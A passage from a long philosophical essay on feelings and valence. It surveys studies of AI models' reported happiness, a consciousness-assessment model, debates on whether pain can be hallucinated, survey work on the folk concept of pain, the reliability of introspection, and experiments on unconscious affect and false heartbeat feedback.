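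Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as the model's own, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were reasonably consistent, especially from larger models, and correlated moderately (0.47) with the models' ratings of their own happiness. A model without valence could give such answers by working out which conversation a person would have enjoyed more. Han and colleagues trained a small model to collect gold and avoid mould in a maze, and looked for an internal "welfare" dimension. Williams concludes that the three studies don't adequately distinguish valence from preferences, value judgments or role-play, and that they leave key aspects of valence untested.

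*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to assess consciousness in machines without relying on a single theory. The model covers 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a representation of itself. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator. The model then calculates the probability of consciousness under each perspective and averages the results, giving more weight to perspectives that experts find plausible. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly supported it in chickens.

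In this model, a sign of valence can make consciousness more or less probable, but it isn't a requirement. For example, experts may have to judge whether a system systematically prefers certain activities, and their judgment depends on what they count as a genuine preference. We can't use the model to determine whether consciousness depends on affect, because each perspective already includes a view about which features matter.

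McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, proposes assessing valence separately from consciousness. We can know that sharks don't experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious, because their eyes can't tell colours apart. Similarly, if an AI has no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland can accept Solms's view that all feelings are felt, because the proposal requires only that some unconscious states would be feelings if they were conscious.

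This is a sensible way to find out whether a machine could suffer. But McClelland also assumes that what makes a state conscious is different from what makes it good or bad, which contradicts the source claim. If the capacity claim is true, the comparison with sharks also fails, because a shark without colour vision may still see in black and white, while a machine with no capacity for affect couldn't experience anything.

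## Can anyone hallucinate a pain?

It's reasonable to doubt whether Solms's agent feels thirsty, but few people doubt their own pain, and many philosophers think they would be wrong to. On the traditional view, pain has no gap between appearance and reality, so whatever feels like pain is pain. In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) attribute this view to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1785 that a pain "when it is not felt, has no existence". If this view is right, people can't hallucinate pains, though they can hallucinate men, insects and ringing phones. That looks like a good reason to trust feelings more than hallucinations.

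### Pink elephants and heat

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) wrote that someone can have a "pink elephant hallucination" but not a "pain hallucination". He argued that if you can't tell your situation from one in which you are in pain, you are in pain, whereas there may be no pink elephant even if you can't tell your situation from one in which there is. For the same reason, he thought nobody could hallucinate an *absence* of pain.

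Putnam was arguing against logical behaviourism, the view that talk about pain is really talk about behaviour. He wasn't trying to show that pains are especially trustworthy. Behaviourists could point out that people can have polio without knowing it but can't have severe pain without knowing it, and could try to explain this difference by tying pain to what people sincerely say. Putnam explained it without mentioning behaviour. To show that someone can be in pain without the usual behaviour, he imagined "super-spartans", who suffer agonies but never wince and who mention their pain only in pleasant voices.

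Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, contrasts pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, and people usually detect it through a sensation, but either can occur without the other. A fire would be hot even if nobody were there to feel it, and someone could have the sensation when nothing nearby was hot. Kripke thinks pain and the feeling of pain can't occur separately, because the pain is the feeling. In his illustration, God could create heat just by setting molecules in motion, but would have to do more to make creatures feel it. Once God had created a feeling of pain, he wouldn't have to do anything more to make it a pain.

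Kripke used this contrast against theories that identify pain with a physical process, such as the stimulation of certain nerve fibres. If heat is molecular motion, it couldn't have been anything else, although it seems that it could. Kripke says it seems so because we imagine something else causing the sensation of heat. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that felt like pain would be pain.

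### Comparing like with like

Putnam compares a pain with an elephant, and Kripke compares it with heat, so neither compares it with a hallucinatory experience. Kripke's reasoning applies just as well to the *sensation* of heat. He says that to be in a situation just like one in which you had a sensation is to have that sensation. Similarly, Putnam's reasoning implies that if you can't tell your situation from one in which you seem to see a pink elephant, you do seem to see one.

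*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* argues that if we defined heat as the sensation of heat, as Kripke defines pain by its feeling, then heat would have no gap between appearance and reality either. That definition would be inconvenient, since it implies that a fire with nobody near it isn't hot. But the fact that we could define heat this way suggests that the contrast between heat and pain depends a lot on how we define the two words.

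In *Pain, Perception, and the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, Park (2017) says that contrasting pain with perception in this way is a category mistake. He thinks pains represent actual or potential damage to the body. On his view, damage corresponds to a stick in water, and pain corresponds to the visual experience of the stick. An undamaged leg can feel damaged, just as a straight stick can look bent. Park agrees that people can't seem to be in pain without being in pain, at least after careful consideration, but he thinks the same is true of visual experiences.

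Park's comparison seems right even if pains don't represent damage. Putnam's and Kripke's arguments show only that a feeling is occurring, and the patient in Lund who saw a man by the bed could use the same arguments just as well to show that a visual experience was occurring.

### The paradox of pain

People don't always talk about pain as if it were an experience. They say that they have a pain in the thigh, and they rub the thigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* compares two reports:

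- I see a dark discoloration on the back of my right hand.
- I feel a sharp pain in the back of my right hand.

"I see a discoloration in my hand" and "I feel a pain in my hand" both seem to describe something in the hand. If I learn that I hallucinated the discoloration, I will take back the first report and say only that I seemed to see one. But I won't take back my report of pain if a doctor finds nothing wrong with my hand.

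It is then hard to say what I was locating in my hand. It can't be damage, because there may not be any. It can't be the experience either, because experiences are in the head if they are anywhere. This is the paradox of pain. Taken at face value, the pain is an object in my hand that only I can detect and that stops existing when I stop feeling it. Sense-datum theorists accept such private objects and extend the idea to hallucinations. In their view, someone who hallucinates a red apple is aware of a mental object that really is red and apple-shaped.

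Perceptual theories of pain give a less extravagant answer. Byrne (2011), in *Hmm… Hill on the paradox of pain*, explains that on such a theory, someone with a pain in their toe typically perceives a disturbance in the toe. The location would then be part of what the experience is about. The Lund patient hallucinated a man by the bed, but nobody concludes that the experience was by the bed. "A pain in my hand" may similarly mean an experience in which something seems to be wrong with my hand. This makes the location of pain much less mysterious, though it doesn't show whether people ordinarily understand pain this way.

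### Jenny's ankle

Philosophers have often defended the traditional view as common sense. Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma (2013), in *Hallucinating Pain*, tested this by asking people with little training in philosophy. In one story, Jenny is taking part in a trial of an antidepressant that may have strange side effects. She is walking down the street when it suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. 64.5% of participants said it was possible that she had merely hallucinated the pain.

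Sytsma and Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Pain*, followed this up by asking 110 people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that someone could hallucinate various things. The average was 5.03 for a throbbing pain, 4.95 for a demonic voice and 4.50 for a pink elephant. Another 103 people first read an explanation of what a hallucination is. Their averages were 4.43 for the pain, 4.70 for the voice and 4.35 for the elephant, and only about half of them agreed that someone could hallucinate a pain.

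These results are some evidence against the view that ordinary people find hallucinated pains absurd. But the low scores for the elephant suggest that many participants were unsure what the researchers were asking. A pink elephant is a standard example of something people hallucinate, so one would expect scores close to 7.

It is also unclear what people meant when they said that Jenny might have hallucinated her pain. They may have meant that the drug was causing the feeling and nothing was wrong with her ankle, which Putnam could accept. He would disagree only if they meant that her ankle didn't hurt. A follow-up question about whether it hurt would have helped to tell these two meanings apart.

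Questions about illusions have the same problem. In another survey, 81.2% of 101 people said that a pain could feel "hurtful" when it was "really not hurtful at all". Their answers don't necessarily contradict the traditional view, because "hurtful" can mean harmful, and everyone accepts that a harmless pain can feel as if it is doing harm.

### Pains that nobody feels

Reuter and Sytsma also asked about the opposite case, a pain that exists but isn't felt. They ran 17 studies with more than 1,600 people. In one story, Sally burns her hand at work and takes a painkiller. A doctor presses the hand and she says it doesn't hurt, but the next morning it hurts again. In another, a soldier named Greg is shot through the leg, tells a medic he feels no pain, and dies soon afterwards.

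| Case | Participants | Said there was a pain that the person didn't feel |
|---|---|---|
| A badly injured patient absorbed in a book, film or conversation | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally, while the painkiller was working | 67 | 67.2% |
| George Orwell, before his broken arm began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Greg, who died without feeling anything | 97 | 67.0% |

In the other cases, someone feels pain at some point, so people might assume that the pain still exists between the times it is felt, as a train does when it passes through a tunnel. Greg's case matters because he never feels the pain, which rules out that assumption. Reuter and Sytsma replicated the result with another 106 people, 63.2% of whom said that Greg had a pain.

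Reuter and Sytsma tentatively conclude that most people think of pains as states of the body that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Sytsma and Reuter found more support for this using a story about conjoined twins, Johnny and Tommy, who share an injured foot. Only Johnny has taken a painkiller. When a doctor presses the foot, Tommy cries out and Johnny says it doesn't hurt at all. Of the 300 people who passed a comprehension check, 83.7% said there was a pain in the foot that Johnny didn't feel. This fell to 65.7% of 166 people when the answer was worded so that the pain was "literally" in the foot.

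They also searched Google for German phrases. "I have a big pain" and its variants got 764 hits, compared with 181 for "I feel a big pain". For small pains, "feel" was more common, with 54 hits to 23 for "have". Sytsma and Reuter compare this to people saying a shirt "looks" blue when they are unsure of its colour, and infer that people distinguish feeling a pain from really having one. But people may simply prefer "feel" for anything faint. The pattern also failed for one of the German words for a slight pain, which people more often say they "have" than "feel".

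None of this undermines Solms's claim that nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. If participants used "pain" to mean a condition of Sally's hand, they could say she had an unfelt pain and still agree that she had no unfelt feeling.

### More than one idea of pain

Borg, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?*, doubt that people think of pain only as a state of the body. In some earlier surveys, most people said no when asked whether a pain was "in the mind", but Borg and colleagues point out that the question can sound like asking whether someone is making the pain up. The surveys also concentrated on sudden injuries, such as stubbed toes. People with fibromyalgia, whose pain may move around or spread through the whole body, might think of pain differently.

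They then wrote their own stories and got the opposite result. Maya, an ice skater, injures her wrist in a fall. It swells and bruises, but she later says it never hurt. Participants rated the statement that she "had pain from this injury" on a scale from 1 (clearly agree) to 7 (clearly disagree), and the average was 5.79. In another story, conjoined twins scrape their shared leg and only one says it hurts. Participants mostly denied that the other twin had pain (5.70).

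Maya and Greg are in much the same position, since both are injured and neither ever feels pain. But most people said Greg had a pain, while people tended to deny that Maya did. The wording probably explains the difference. Readers of Greg's story first learn that wounded soldiers often feel severe pain once a battle is over, which suggests that he had a pain he had not yet felt. Maya looks back on her whole injury and says it was never painful.

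Borg and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of pain is "polyeidic", meaning that it contains several ideas, and different ones become prominent in different contexts. *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* (Borg, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot study of 69 people that found this even within one group. On a scale where 7 meant strong agreement, participants gave an average of 5.32 to "All pains hurt" and about 5.5 to the statement that a pain is still there when someone gets distracted from it.

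A person could consistently accept both if they thought that every pain must hurt at some point but needn't hurt all the time. Reuter and Sytsma's results suggest that many people think this. When they asked 264 people whether all, most, some or no pains hurt, 41.3% chose "all". When they asked another 155 how much of the time a pain hurts, only 12.9% said all of it. But this can't explain why people would say that Greg had a pain, so "pain" probably has more than one ordinary use.

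If it is, the question whether anyone can hallucinate a pain has two answers. In the sense Putnam and Kripke had in mind, nobody can. But if a pain is a state of the body, a person hallucinates one whenever they have the feeling without that state.

### Phantom limbs, referred pain and the thermal grill

A pain can be real and still mislead someone about its location and cause. In phantom-limb pain, an amputee may feel pain in a hand that is no longer there. The pain seems to signal damage to the hand, but its cause must be elsewhere, in the remaining nerves, the spinal cord or the brain. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, vibrating or electrically stimulating the stump relieves the pain in some patients. A mirror that makes the missing limb appear to move and be touched may also help.

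In referred pain, a person feels pain in one part of the body because something is wrong in another. Someone having a heart attack, for example, may feel pain in their left arm. They would be right to think they need a doctor but mistaken about where the doctor should look. Reuter and Sytsma describe two studies in which Americans and South Koreans said where such a pain was located. Large majorities in both countries placed it in the body, either where the person felt it or where the damage was, and few placed it in the mind.

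The thermal grill is a set of alternating warm and cool bars, at roughly 40 °C and 20 °C. Neither temperature hurts on its own, but many people who lay a hand across the bars feel a burning pain. They correctly sense that the pain is in the hand touching the bars and that the bars are causing it, and are wrong only about the danger, since nothing in the grill is hot enough to burn them. Although scientists call this an illusion, only the scorching heat is illusory, and the pain is real.

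The International Association for the Study of Pain has long defined pain as an unpleasant experience. Its guidance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that if people without any injury describe pain in the way that injured people do, doctors should accept it as pain. If pains were instead states of damaged body parts, the amputee and the person touching the grill would be hallucinating theirs, and it would be odd to tell an amputee seeking treatment that the pain was a hallucination.

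Even so, a person may report a pain that they don't feel. *In search of conditioned pain* (Ryckeghem, 2023) describes three experiments on whether people can learn to feel pain in response to a signal that previously came with a painful stimulus. The first found no evidence of this, while the other two found some. The positive results may be due to response bias, in which people say they felt pain because they expected to. If so, they falsely reported a pain rather than hallucinating one, which is possible even if a feeling itself can't be false.

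### How much depends on the names?

In *Understanding Neuroplastic Pain* (2026), ASRA, an American society for pain medicine, describes an experiment in which a researcher strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. When the researcher stops stroking the real hand but continues with the rubber one, people often report that they still feel touch on their real hand. We would say they feel a touch that isn't there. But if they felt pain in the real hand instead, we wouldn't say the pain wasn't there. In both cases, a person has an experience without its usual cause. We describe the cases differently because "touch" usually names an event at the skin, while "pain" usually names an experience.

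This difference isn't limited to feelings. Someone with tinnitus hears ringing in a silent room, but we don't say they are hallucinating their tinnitus, because "tinnitus" names the experience. They might also keep saying "I hear ringing" after learning that the room is silent. This supports Park's claim that people don't always withdraw reports about what they perceive when the evidence goes against them. "Sprain", by contrast, names a condition of the body, so a person can feel as though they have a sprained ankle and be wrong.

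Whether someone was in pain can depend partly on what we decide to call pain. Park discusses an experiment by Leknes and colleagues in which people received moderately painful heat. They rated it as unpleasant when the alternative was harmless warmth, but as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. Peter Carruthers concludes that a moderate pain can be pleasant. Park replies that if the feeling was pleasant, it wasn't pain. Park and Carruthers agree on how people rated the heat and disagree mainly about whether "pain" is the right word for what those people felt.

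The contrast Putnam drew therefore comes almost entirely from how we name experiences. If we named visual experiences the way we name pains, nobody could hallucinate them either, and if we named pains by the damage they seem to signal, people would often hallucinate them. So pains don't deserve more credence than hallucinations just because nobody can hallucinate a pain in Putnam's sense.

The names have a practical basis, though. Someone who hears a phone ring usually wants to know whether anybody is calling, so it makes sense to describe what they hear by its source. An amputee with a painful phantom hand has a problem even though the hand is gone, and needs a word for it that doesn't depend on finding an injury.

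## How accurately do people know what they feel?

People may be wrong about what they are feeling. Philosophers often illustrate this with a story about a college student at a fraternity initiation. The other members show him a razor, blindfold him and tell him they are about to cut his throat. He feels something on his throat and takes it for pain, but a second or so later he realises it was only the cold of an icicle.

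### Pain, cold or a hasty guess

The philosopher Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, traces the story through Derk Pereboom and Christopher Hill to Rogers Albritton. In Hill's interpretation, the student felt cold throughout but mistook it for pain because he expected pain. Kammerer compares him to someone who expects a table to be yellow and so might not look carefully and judge that it is yellow, even though it looks white to them.

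Pereboom explores a more radical idea, that introspection systematically presents our experiences as having qualities they lack. The student's case supports this only if his sensation of cold appeared to him as pain, as a white table can look yellow under coloured light. Kammerer doubts that we can make sense of this. If everything appeared to the student just as it does in pain, and would have kept doing so however carefully he attended, most of us would say that he really was in pain for a moment.

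The student may also have made up his mind before attending to the sensation. This version of Hill's interpretation is more encouraging about introspection, because it suggests that the student would have got the answer right if he had taken a moment to check.

Kammerer finds Hill's interpretation convincing, but the story doesn't settle what the student felt. The student gave his later verdict from memory, after learning about the icicle. It's plausible that he briefly felt pain, since circumstances can change how people rate a sensation, as they did in the experiment by Leknes and colleagues. It would help if the others held the icicle in place for longer. If the student attended closely and still reported pain, it would be hard to insist that he felt only cold. If he stopped reporting pain as soon as he attended, it would be more likely that he had judged hastily, though attending might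 also have ended a real pain.

Even if he was wrong, his mistake lasted about a second and he was terrified, so it is a weak reason to distrust what people say about their feelings when they are calmer.

### Schwitzgebel and the dishes

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect calmly and carefully. He asks whether joy always feels the same or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether an emotion is anything more than a feeling of bodily changes. Most people have felt joy and anger many times, but they can't answer these questions as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has.

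In his example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely tries to find out whether he is, finds no anger and says so. He thinks he is usually wrong in such situations, and that his wife can tell what he feels from his face better than he can by introspection.

A man's face may well show that he is angry, but it is weaker evidence that he *feels* angry, because he might simply be disposed to snap at people. Schwitzgebel considers this possibility but finds it implausible that anger is unfelt whenever people fail to notice it. That seems right, but it is hard to say in which cases they have overlooked a feeling.

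Schwitzgebel's evidence about vision is better. Many people think they see a wide area of their desk in sharp detail at any one moment. He suggests fixing your eyes on a point ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. This tests what people can detect, not what they experience. But when he asks people to reflect on their visual experience away from the point they are looking at, most decide they were wrong to think it was clear. If their first judgment was right and the new one is wrong, they have still made a large mistake about their own experience.

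Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument about thought. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar spent a week discussing whether thinking involves its own kind of experience, beyond mental images and feelings. At the end, 17 said yes and 8 said no. Either their minds differ enormously or some of them were wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel thinks error is more likely, because he expects people's experience, like their feet and livers, to vary only within limits.

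Some people object that nobody can be wrong about how things seem to them. Schwitzgebel replies that "seems" can express an opinion, as in "It seems to me that the Democrats will lose", or describe an experience, as in "the top line seems longer", said of a familiar illusion. A person looking at a cross can be unsure whether its vertical line looks longer than its horizontal one, and can change their mind, so they can apparently be mistaken about how it looks.

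If people can be this wrong about sight and thought, introspection is fallible about more than feelings, so Schwitzgebel's argument gives us no reason to trust a report of a feeling less than a report of a visual experience. His argument also offers an explanation for why people are so confident about both. Nobody can prove them wrong about their own experience, so they rarely have to admit a mistake.

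### Moods that escape notice

The philosopher Dan Haybron has argued that people are often ignorant of their own moods and emotions. They can be wrong about what they feel, how strongly they feel it and what it is about, partly because identifying an emotion takes interpretation. Moods are especially easy to miss, since they can last for hours and needn't be about anything. Someone may realise that they have been tense all afternoon only when the tension lifts. If they felt tense all along, they would have been wrong to say earlier that they felt fine.

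They may also have felt tense without noticing it. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it. For example, readers sometimes realize that their mind has wandered and they don't know what they've been reading. They were conscious of their thoughts but hadn't noticed that their mind was wandering. A person could similarly enjoy a walk without noticing their enjoyment.

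Asking people how they feel should fix this kind of inattention, because the question makes them check. Haybron's claim is more worrying, because he thinks introspection can miss even the broad character of an experience. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* points out that if people don't know how happy they are, measuring happiness by asking them is in doubt. Much of the evidence about whether people can feel neither good nor bad also comes from self-reports, so it is open to the same doubt.

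### The security of a pinch

Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain or the experience of seeing a bright red object straight ahead, but he thinks relying on these examples "rigs the game". People confuse mild pains with itches or tingles, and struggle to say exactly where a pain is. A football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Schwitzgebel also suggests that some people with psychosomatic pain may believe in a pain that doesn't exist.

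The philosopher Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, distinguishes between picking out an experience and categorising it. A person can pick out a bird in the sky as "that thing there" without recognising it as a bird. Similarly, someone can pick out a sensation and wish it would stop without knowing whether to call it an itch or a pain. Most of Schwitzgebel's examples of mild pain involve mistakes about the category, and a person can make these mistakes while still knowing that they are having *this* sensation.

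Bayne also points out that we can't infer much about easy cases from difficult ones. A person who can't say whether joy is in the head or the gut may still be right that their thumb hurts. This seems correct, and the reverse inference is just as weak, since being right about vivid pain doesn't show that people know their moods.

Bayne quotes Brie Gertler, who describes pinching herself and attending to the experience. She finds it nearly impossible to doubt that the experience has the quality it seems to have. She also thinks her judgment doesn't rest on background assumptions, such as that a pinch caused the experience. Bayne accepts that introspection can't prove its own reliability, but he thinks we should trust it to some degree until we have a reason not to, as we do with sight.

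Gertler's judgment has better support than the fact that she finds it hard to doubt. When the brain-damaged patient Roger put his hand in ice water, his behaviour and heart rate matched his pain ratings. Agreement like this makes it very unlikely that he was mistaking another sensation for pain. There is no comparable evidence to show whether a person's calm is faintly pleasant.

People are therefore more reliable about an intense pain that they are attending to than about a mild mood. But this difference doesn't separate feelings from other experiences. Someone who hallucinates a large, bright red patch can be about as sure that it looks red as Gertler is that her pinch hurts.

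### Unseen smiles and a fruit drink

If people can overlook a feeling, they might also have affect that they don't feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, consciousness, and social behavior*, distinguish unfelt affect from a felt emotion with an unconscious trigger. For example, phobic people have reported feelings after seeing pictures of snakes that flashed by too quickly to recognise.

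Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to produce a reaction that people wouldn't feel. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them judge whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each one, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. For each student, the eight hidden faces were all happy, all angry or all neutral. The students then poured themselves as much of a fruit-flavoured drink as they wanted. They also rated how they felt, from −5 (unpleasant) to 5 (pleasant), either just before or just after the drink.

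These are the researchers' estimates for a thirsty student, meaning one whose thirst was one standard deviation above average:

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood rating | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after seeing happy faces as after angry ones, but they didn't report feeling any better. If anything, their reported moods were worse after the happy faces, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers later flashed faces and asked the students to choose which of two they had seen. The students were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

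In a second experiment, 29 other students took a single sip and said how much they would pay for a can. Those who answered straight away offered 37 cents after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Those who filled in a mood questionnaire first offered about the same amount after either. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces. The faces had no detectable effect on students' answers to a questionnaire about 20 feelings, or on how delicious or sweet they found the drink.

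These results come from few people and depend heavily on thirst. Across all 39 students in the first experiment, the faces had no detectable effect on how much people poured or drank. The least thirsty students seemed to drink less after happy faces (17 ml) than after angry ones (34 ml), though this too could be chance.

The evidence that nobody's feelings changed is also weak. In the second experiment, students rated their pleasant and unpleasant feelings from 1 to 5. Their average rating for pleasant feelings was higher than their average for unpleasant ones by 1.18 points after happy faces and 1.14 after angry faces, each with a standard error of 0.08. These figures give a rough 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.3 points for the difference between happy and angry faces. So the happy faces could have slightly improved people's moods without the experiment detecting it. Winkielman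 and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it unlikely that a reaction strong enough to change how much people drank would be too weak to feel.

Schwitzgebel's argument makes this reply less persuasive. If he can be angry about the dishes and not notice it even when he looks for it, a thirsty student could also miss a slight improvement in mood. The student's denial would then be an introspective error rather than evidence of unconscious affect.

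The faces also may not have changed how much anyone *liked* the drink. They affected how much people drank, how much they wanted and how much they would pay for it, but not how delicious they found it. That looks more like wanting without liking than like unconscious pleasure, and an unfelt change in wanting needn't have valence.

Another explanation is that the faces simply brought ideas of good or bad to mind. Winkielman and colleagues object that this should have affected the mood ratings and every rating of the drink, and that it doesn't explain why the results depended on thirst but not hunger. Both objections are reasonable, but they rely on a small experiment's failure to find effects.

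### Has the result held up?

Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, partly repeated the result with 50 students. Some saw the emotional faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, which is long enough to see them clearly. Overall, students drank more after happy faces than after negative ones. Those who saw the faces for 10 milliseconds drank an average of about 34 grams after happy faces and 27 grams after negative ones. Thirst increased the effect on drinking but not on pouring.

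The faces again had no detectable effect on mood. Winkielman and Gogolushko call this conclusion "very tentative" and say that establishing it would require much larger samples. They also lost the data from their more detailed mood questionnaire. In a second experiment, with 48 students, pleasant pictures, such as a dog, led to more drinking than unpleasant ones, such as a gun. Thirst made no difference this time. Everyone could see the pictures, so this experiment doesn't test whether unseen ones have an effect.

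Related research on unconscious emotion has a poor record. *Unconscious Emotions: Mindless Citations of Questionable Evidence* (2021), a post on Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological findings, examines a well-known 1993 study in which Murphy and Zajonc reported that unseen smiles made people like Chinese characters more. Each of the study's first two experiments tested unseen faces on few people (16 in the first), and the results look suspiciously tidy. The blogger tried related experiments with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets, and they didn't work. He also estimates that only about 13% of studies in the wider field should have found a significant effect, yet about 90% of the published ones did. This suggests that researchers left many failures unpublished.

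The most famous study of this general kind, which reported that words about old age made people walk more slowly, has also held up poorly. *Elderly Priming* (Replication Index, 2026) reports that large, independent, preregistered studies failed to replicate such effects. None of this shows that the drink experiments are wrong, since they used faces and thirst rather than words about old age. But both sets of drink experiments came from Winkielman's laboratory, and an independent study with hundreds of thirsty people would be much more convincing.

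### A dispute about a word, and one about facts

Solms holds that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, while Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, argue that emotion can be "genuinely unconscious". They disagree less than these statements suggest. Winkielman and Berridge mean that something pleasant or unpleasant can cause a reaction that changes how much people want or value things without changing how they feel. They don't claim that someone could feel happy without feeling it. Solms could accept this and decline to call the reaction a feeling, since he and his colleagues allow that some affective functions don't involve consciousness.

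The factual question is how much of what feelings do can happen without them. If an unfelt reaction can make a thirsty person drink more, some of what Solms says feelings do doesn't require them. He could reply that people don't need feelings for something as easy as pouring a drink, only for situations like the burning building in his example, which the experiments don't test.

Winkielman and Berridge also suggest that the systems behind basic affective reactions evolved before those for conscious awareness. This is compatible with the origin claim, since the first conscious state could still have been affective. But if they are right, affect began without consciousness, and something else had to make it conscious.

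### Representing oneself as afraid

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown apply higher-order theory to emotions. On this theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* explains that, on this kind of view, humans and other animals share circuits beneath the cortex that respond to threats, but an emotional experience also requires processing in the cortex.

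Suppose someone meets a snake. Circuits that include the amygdala may make them freeze and raise their heart rate before they feel anything. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* describes LeDoux's account, in which the person recognises the snake and uses general knowledge to classify it as dangerous. They become afraid when they also represent themselves as part of the situation, so that the danger is to *them*. According to a review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence*, the representation that makes them feel afraid isn't itself conscious.

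Under this theory, feelings and bodily reactions can each occur without the other. A person's defensive circuits could be active without the person being afraid, if they don't represent themselves as afraid. They could also represent themselves as afraid when those circuits are inactive, perhaps because of false information about their heartbeat. They would then really feel afraid, and would be wrong only if they concluded that their body was reacting to a threat.

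On this theory, an unconscious representation determines what a person feels, so it can't misdescribe the feeling. The person can be wrong only by making a further judgment, such as "I'm not afraid, I'm excited". If pain worked the same way, the student with the icicle would have felt pain if his brain represented him as being in pain, even though his skin registered only cold. He would have been mistaken only if the word "pain" came to mind without that representation.

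LeDoux agrees with Solms about the word. As *Understanding Emotions* reports, he used to call the circuits around the amygdala a "fear system", but now thinks this was a mistake and keeps "fear" for the conscious feeling. Their disagreement is about what produces the feeling. If LeDoux is right, fear becomes conscious in the same general way as sight does, and nothing in that explanation requires a creature to have affect in order to see. (Solms's patient without prefrontal lobes is a problem for versions of the theory that rely on that region.)

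A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown go too far in suggesting that only humans are likely to have emotions. It cites Panksepp's evidence that emotional circuits are very similar in all mammals. But LeDoux and Brown can accept this similarity, since they deny that the circuits are enough for fear. Panksepp's evidence that animals seek or avoid stimulation of these circuits is more relevant, but it also doesn't settle whether the animals feel anything.

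According to *The hatching of consciousness*, LeDoux regards what people say as the gold standard for whether they consciously experienced something. This makes the question hard to resolve, because we can't use that standard directly to determine whether a rat is afraid, and it is imperfect even for people if Schwitzgebel is right that they can search for their own anger and fail to find it.

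## How far can a feeling be trusted about the body and the world?

Even when people are right about what they feel, the feeling can mislead them about their body or their surroundings. For example, someone on a balcony may correctly recognize that they are afraid but mistakenly think they are about to fall.

Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett think the brain arrives at feelings much as it arrives at perceptions. It has no direct access to a table or to the amount of sugar in the blood, so it infers what is probably causing the ambiguous signals it receives, partly from what it already expects. On this view, seeing a table is the brain's best guess about the causes of signals from the eyes, and feeling hungry is its best guess about the causes of signals from inside the body. Barrett also thinks that emotions depend on learned concepts, and that the same pounding heart can therefore be part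 of fear in one situation and excitement in another.

Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination". He means that what we perceive is the brain's guess, as it is in a hallucination, but that signals from the senses keep correcting it. If someone moves a table, you see it move. In an ordinary hallucination, the senses mostly fail to correct the brain's guesses. The phrase doesn't mean that tables are unreal or that seeing is as unreliable as hallucinating.

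If feelings are guesses of this kind, how far we can trust one depends on how well signals from the body control it. People have fewer ways to check a feeling than to check something they see. They can walk round a table or ask someone else about it, but they can't look at their own blood sugar. Seth also thinks feelings serve mainly to regulate the body, not to describe it accurately. A feeling of exhaustion that comes too early might protect a runner better than an accurate one.

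### False heartbeats

To test whether beliefs about the body affect feelings, psychologists have given people false information about their own hearts. *The Effect of False Feedback on Cognitive and Fantasy Measures* (Nuttall, 1972) describes the first well-known experiment, which Stuart Valins published in 1966. Men looked at ten *Playboy* pictures of semi-nude women for 15 seconds each while a tape played heartbeats that changed speed during some of the pictures. Valins told some of the men that the heartbeats were their own and others that the sounds had nothing to do with them. Those who believed the heartbeats were theirs later gave higher attractiveness ratings to the pictures during which the heartbeat had sped up or slowed down than to the rest.

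They still had these preferences weeks later. In *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, Valins (2005) also reports that telling men about the deception didn't undo its effect. He concluded that people can persuade themselves they like something because they think their body has reacted to it.

Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Stern, Botto and Herrick (1972), in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback*, suggest that paying attention to the sounds caused real bodily changes. According to Nuttall, they found the same pattern of ratings in people simply told to pay attention to the clicks. Nuttall then showed 104 male students a needle that supposedly measured their arousal. The students gave higher ratings to pictures shown when the needle jumped, even pictures of houses and rooms. In the last of four experiments in *False physiological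 feedback and emotion*, Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) found the effect only in people who said they were supposed to rate such pictures higher. Much of the effect Valins found may therefore have come from people trying to give the expected answer.

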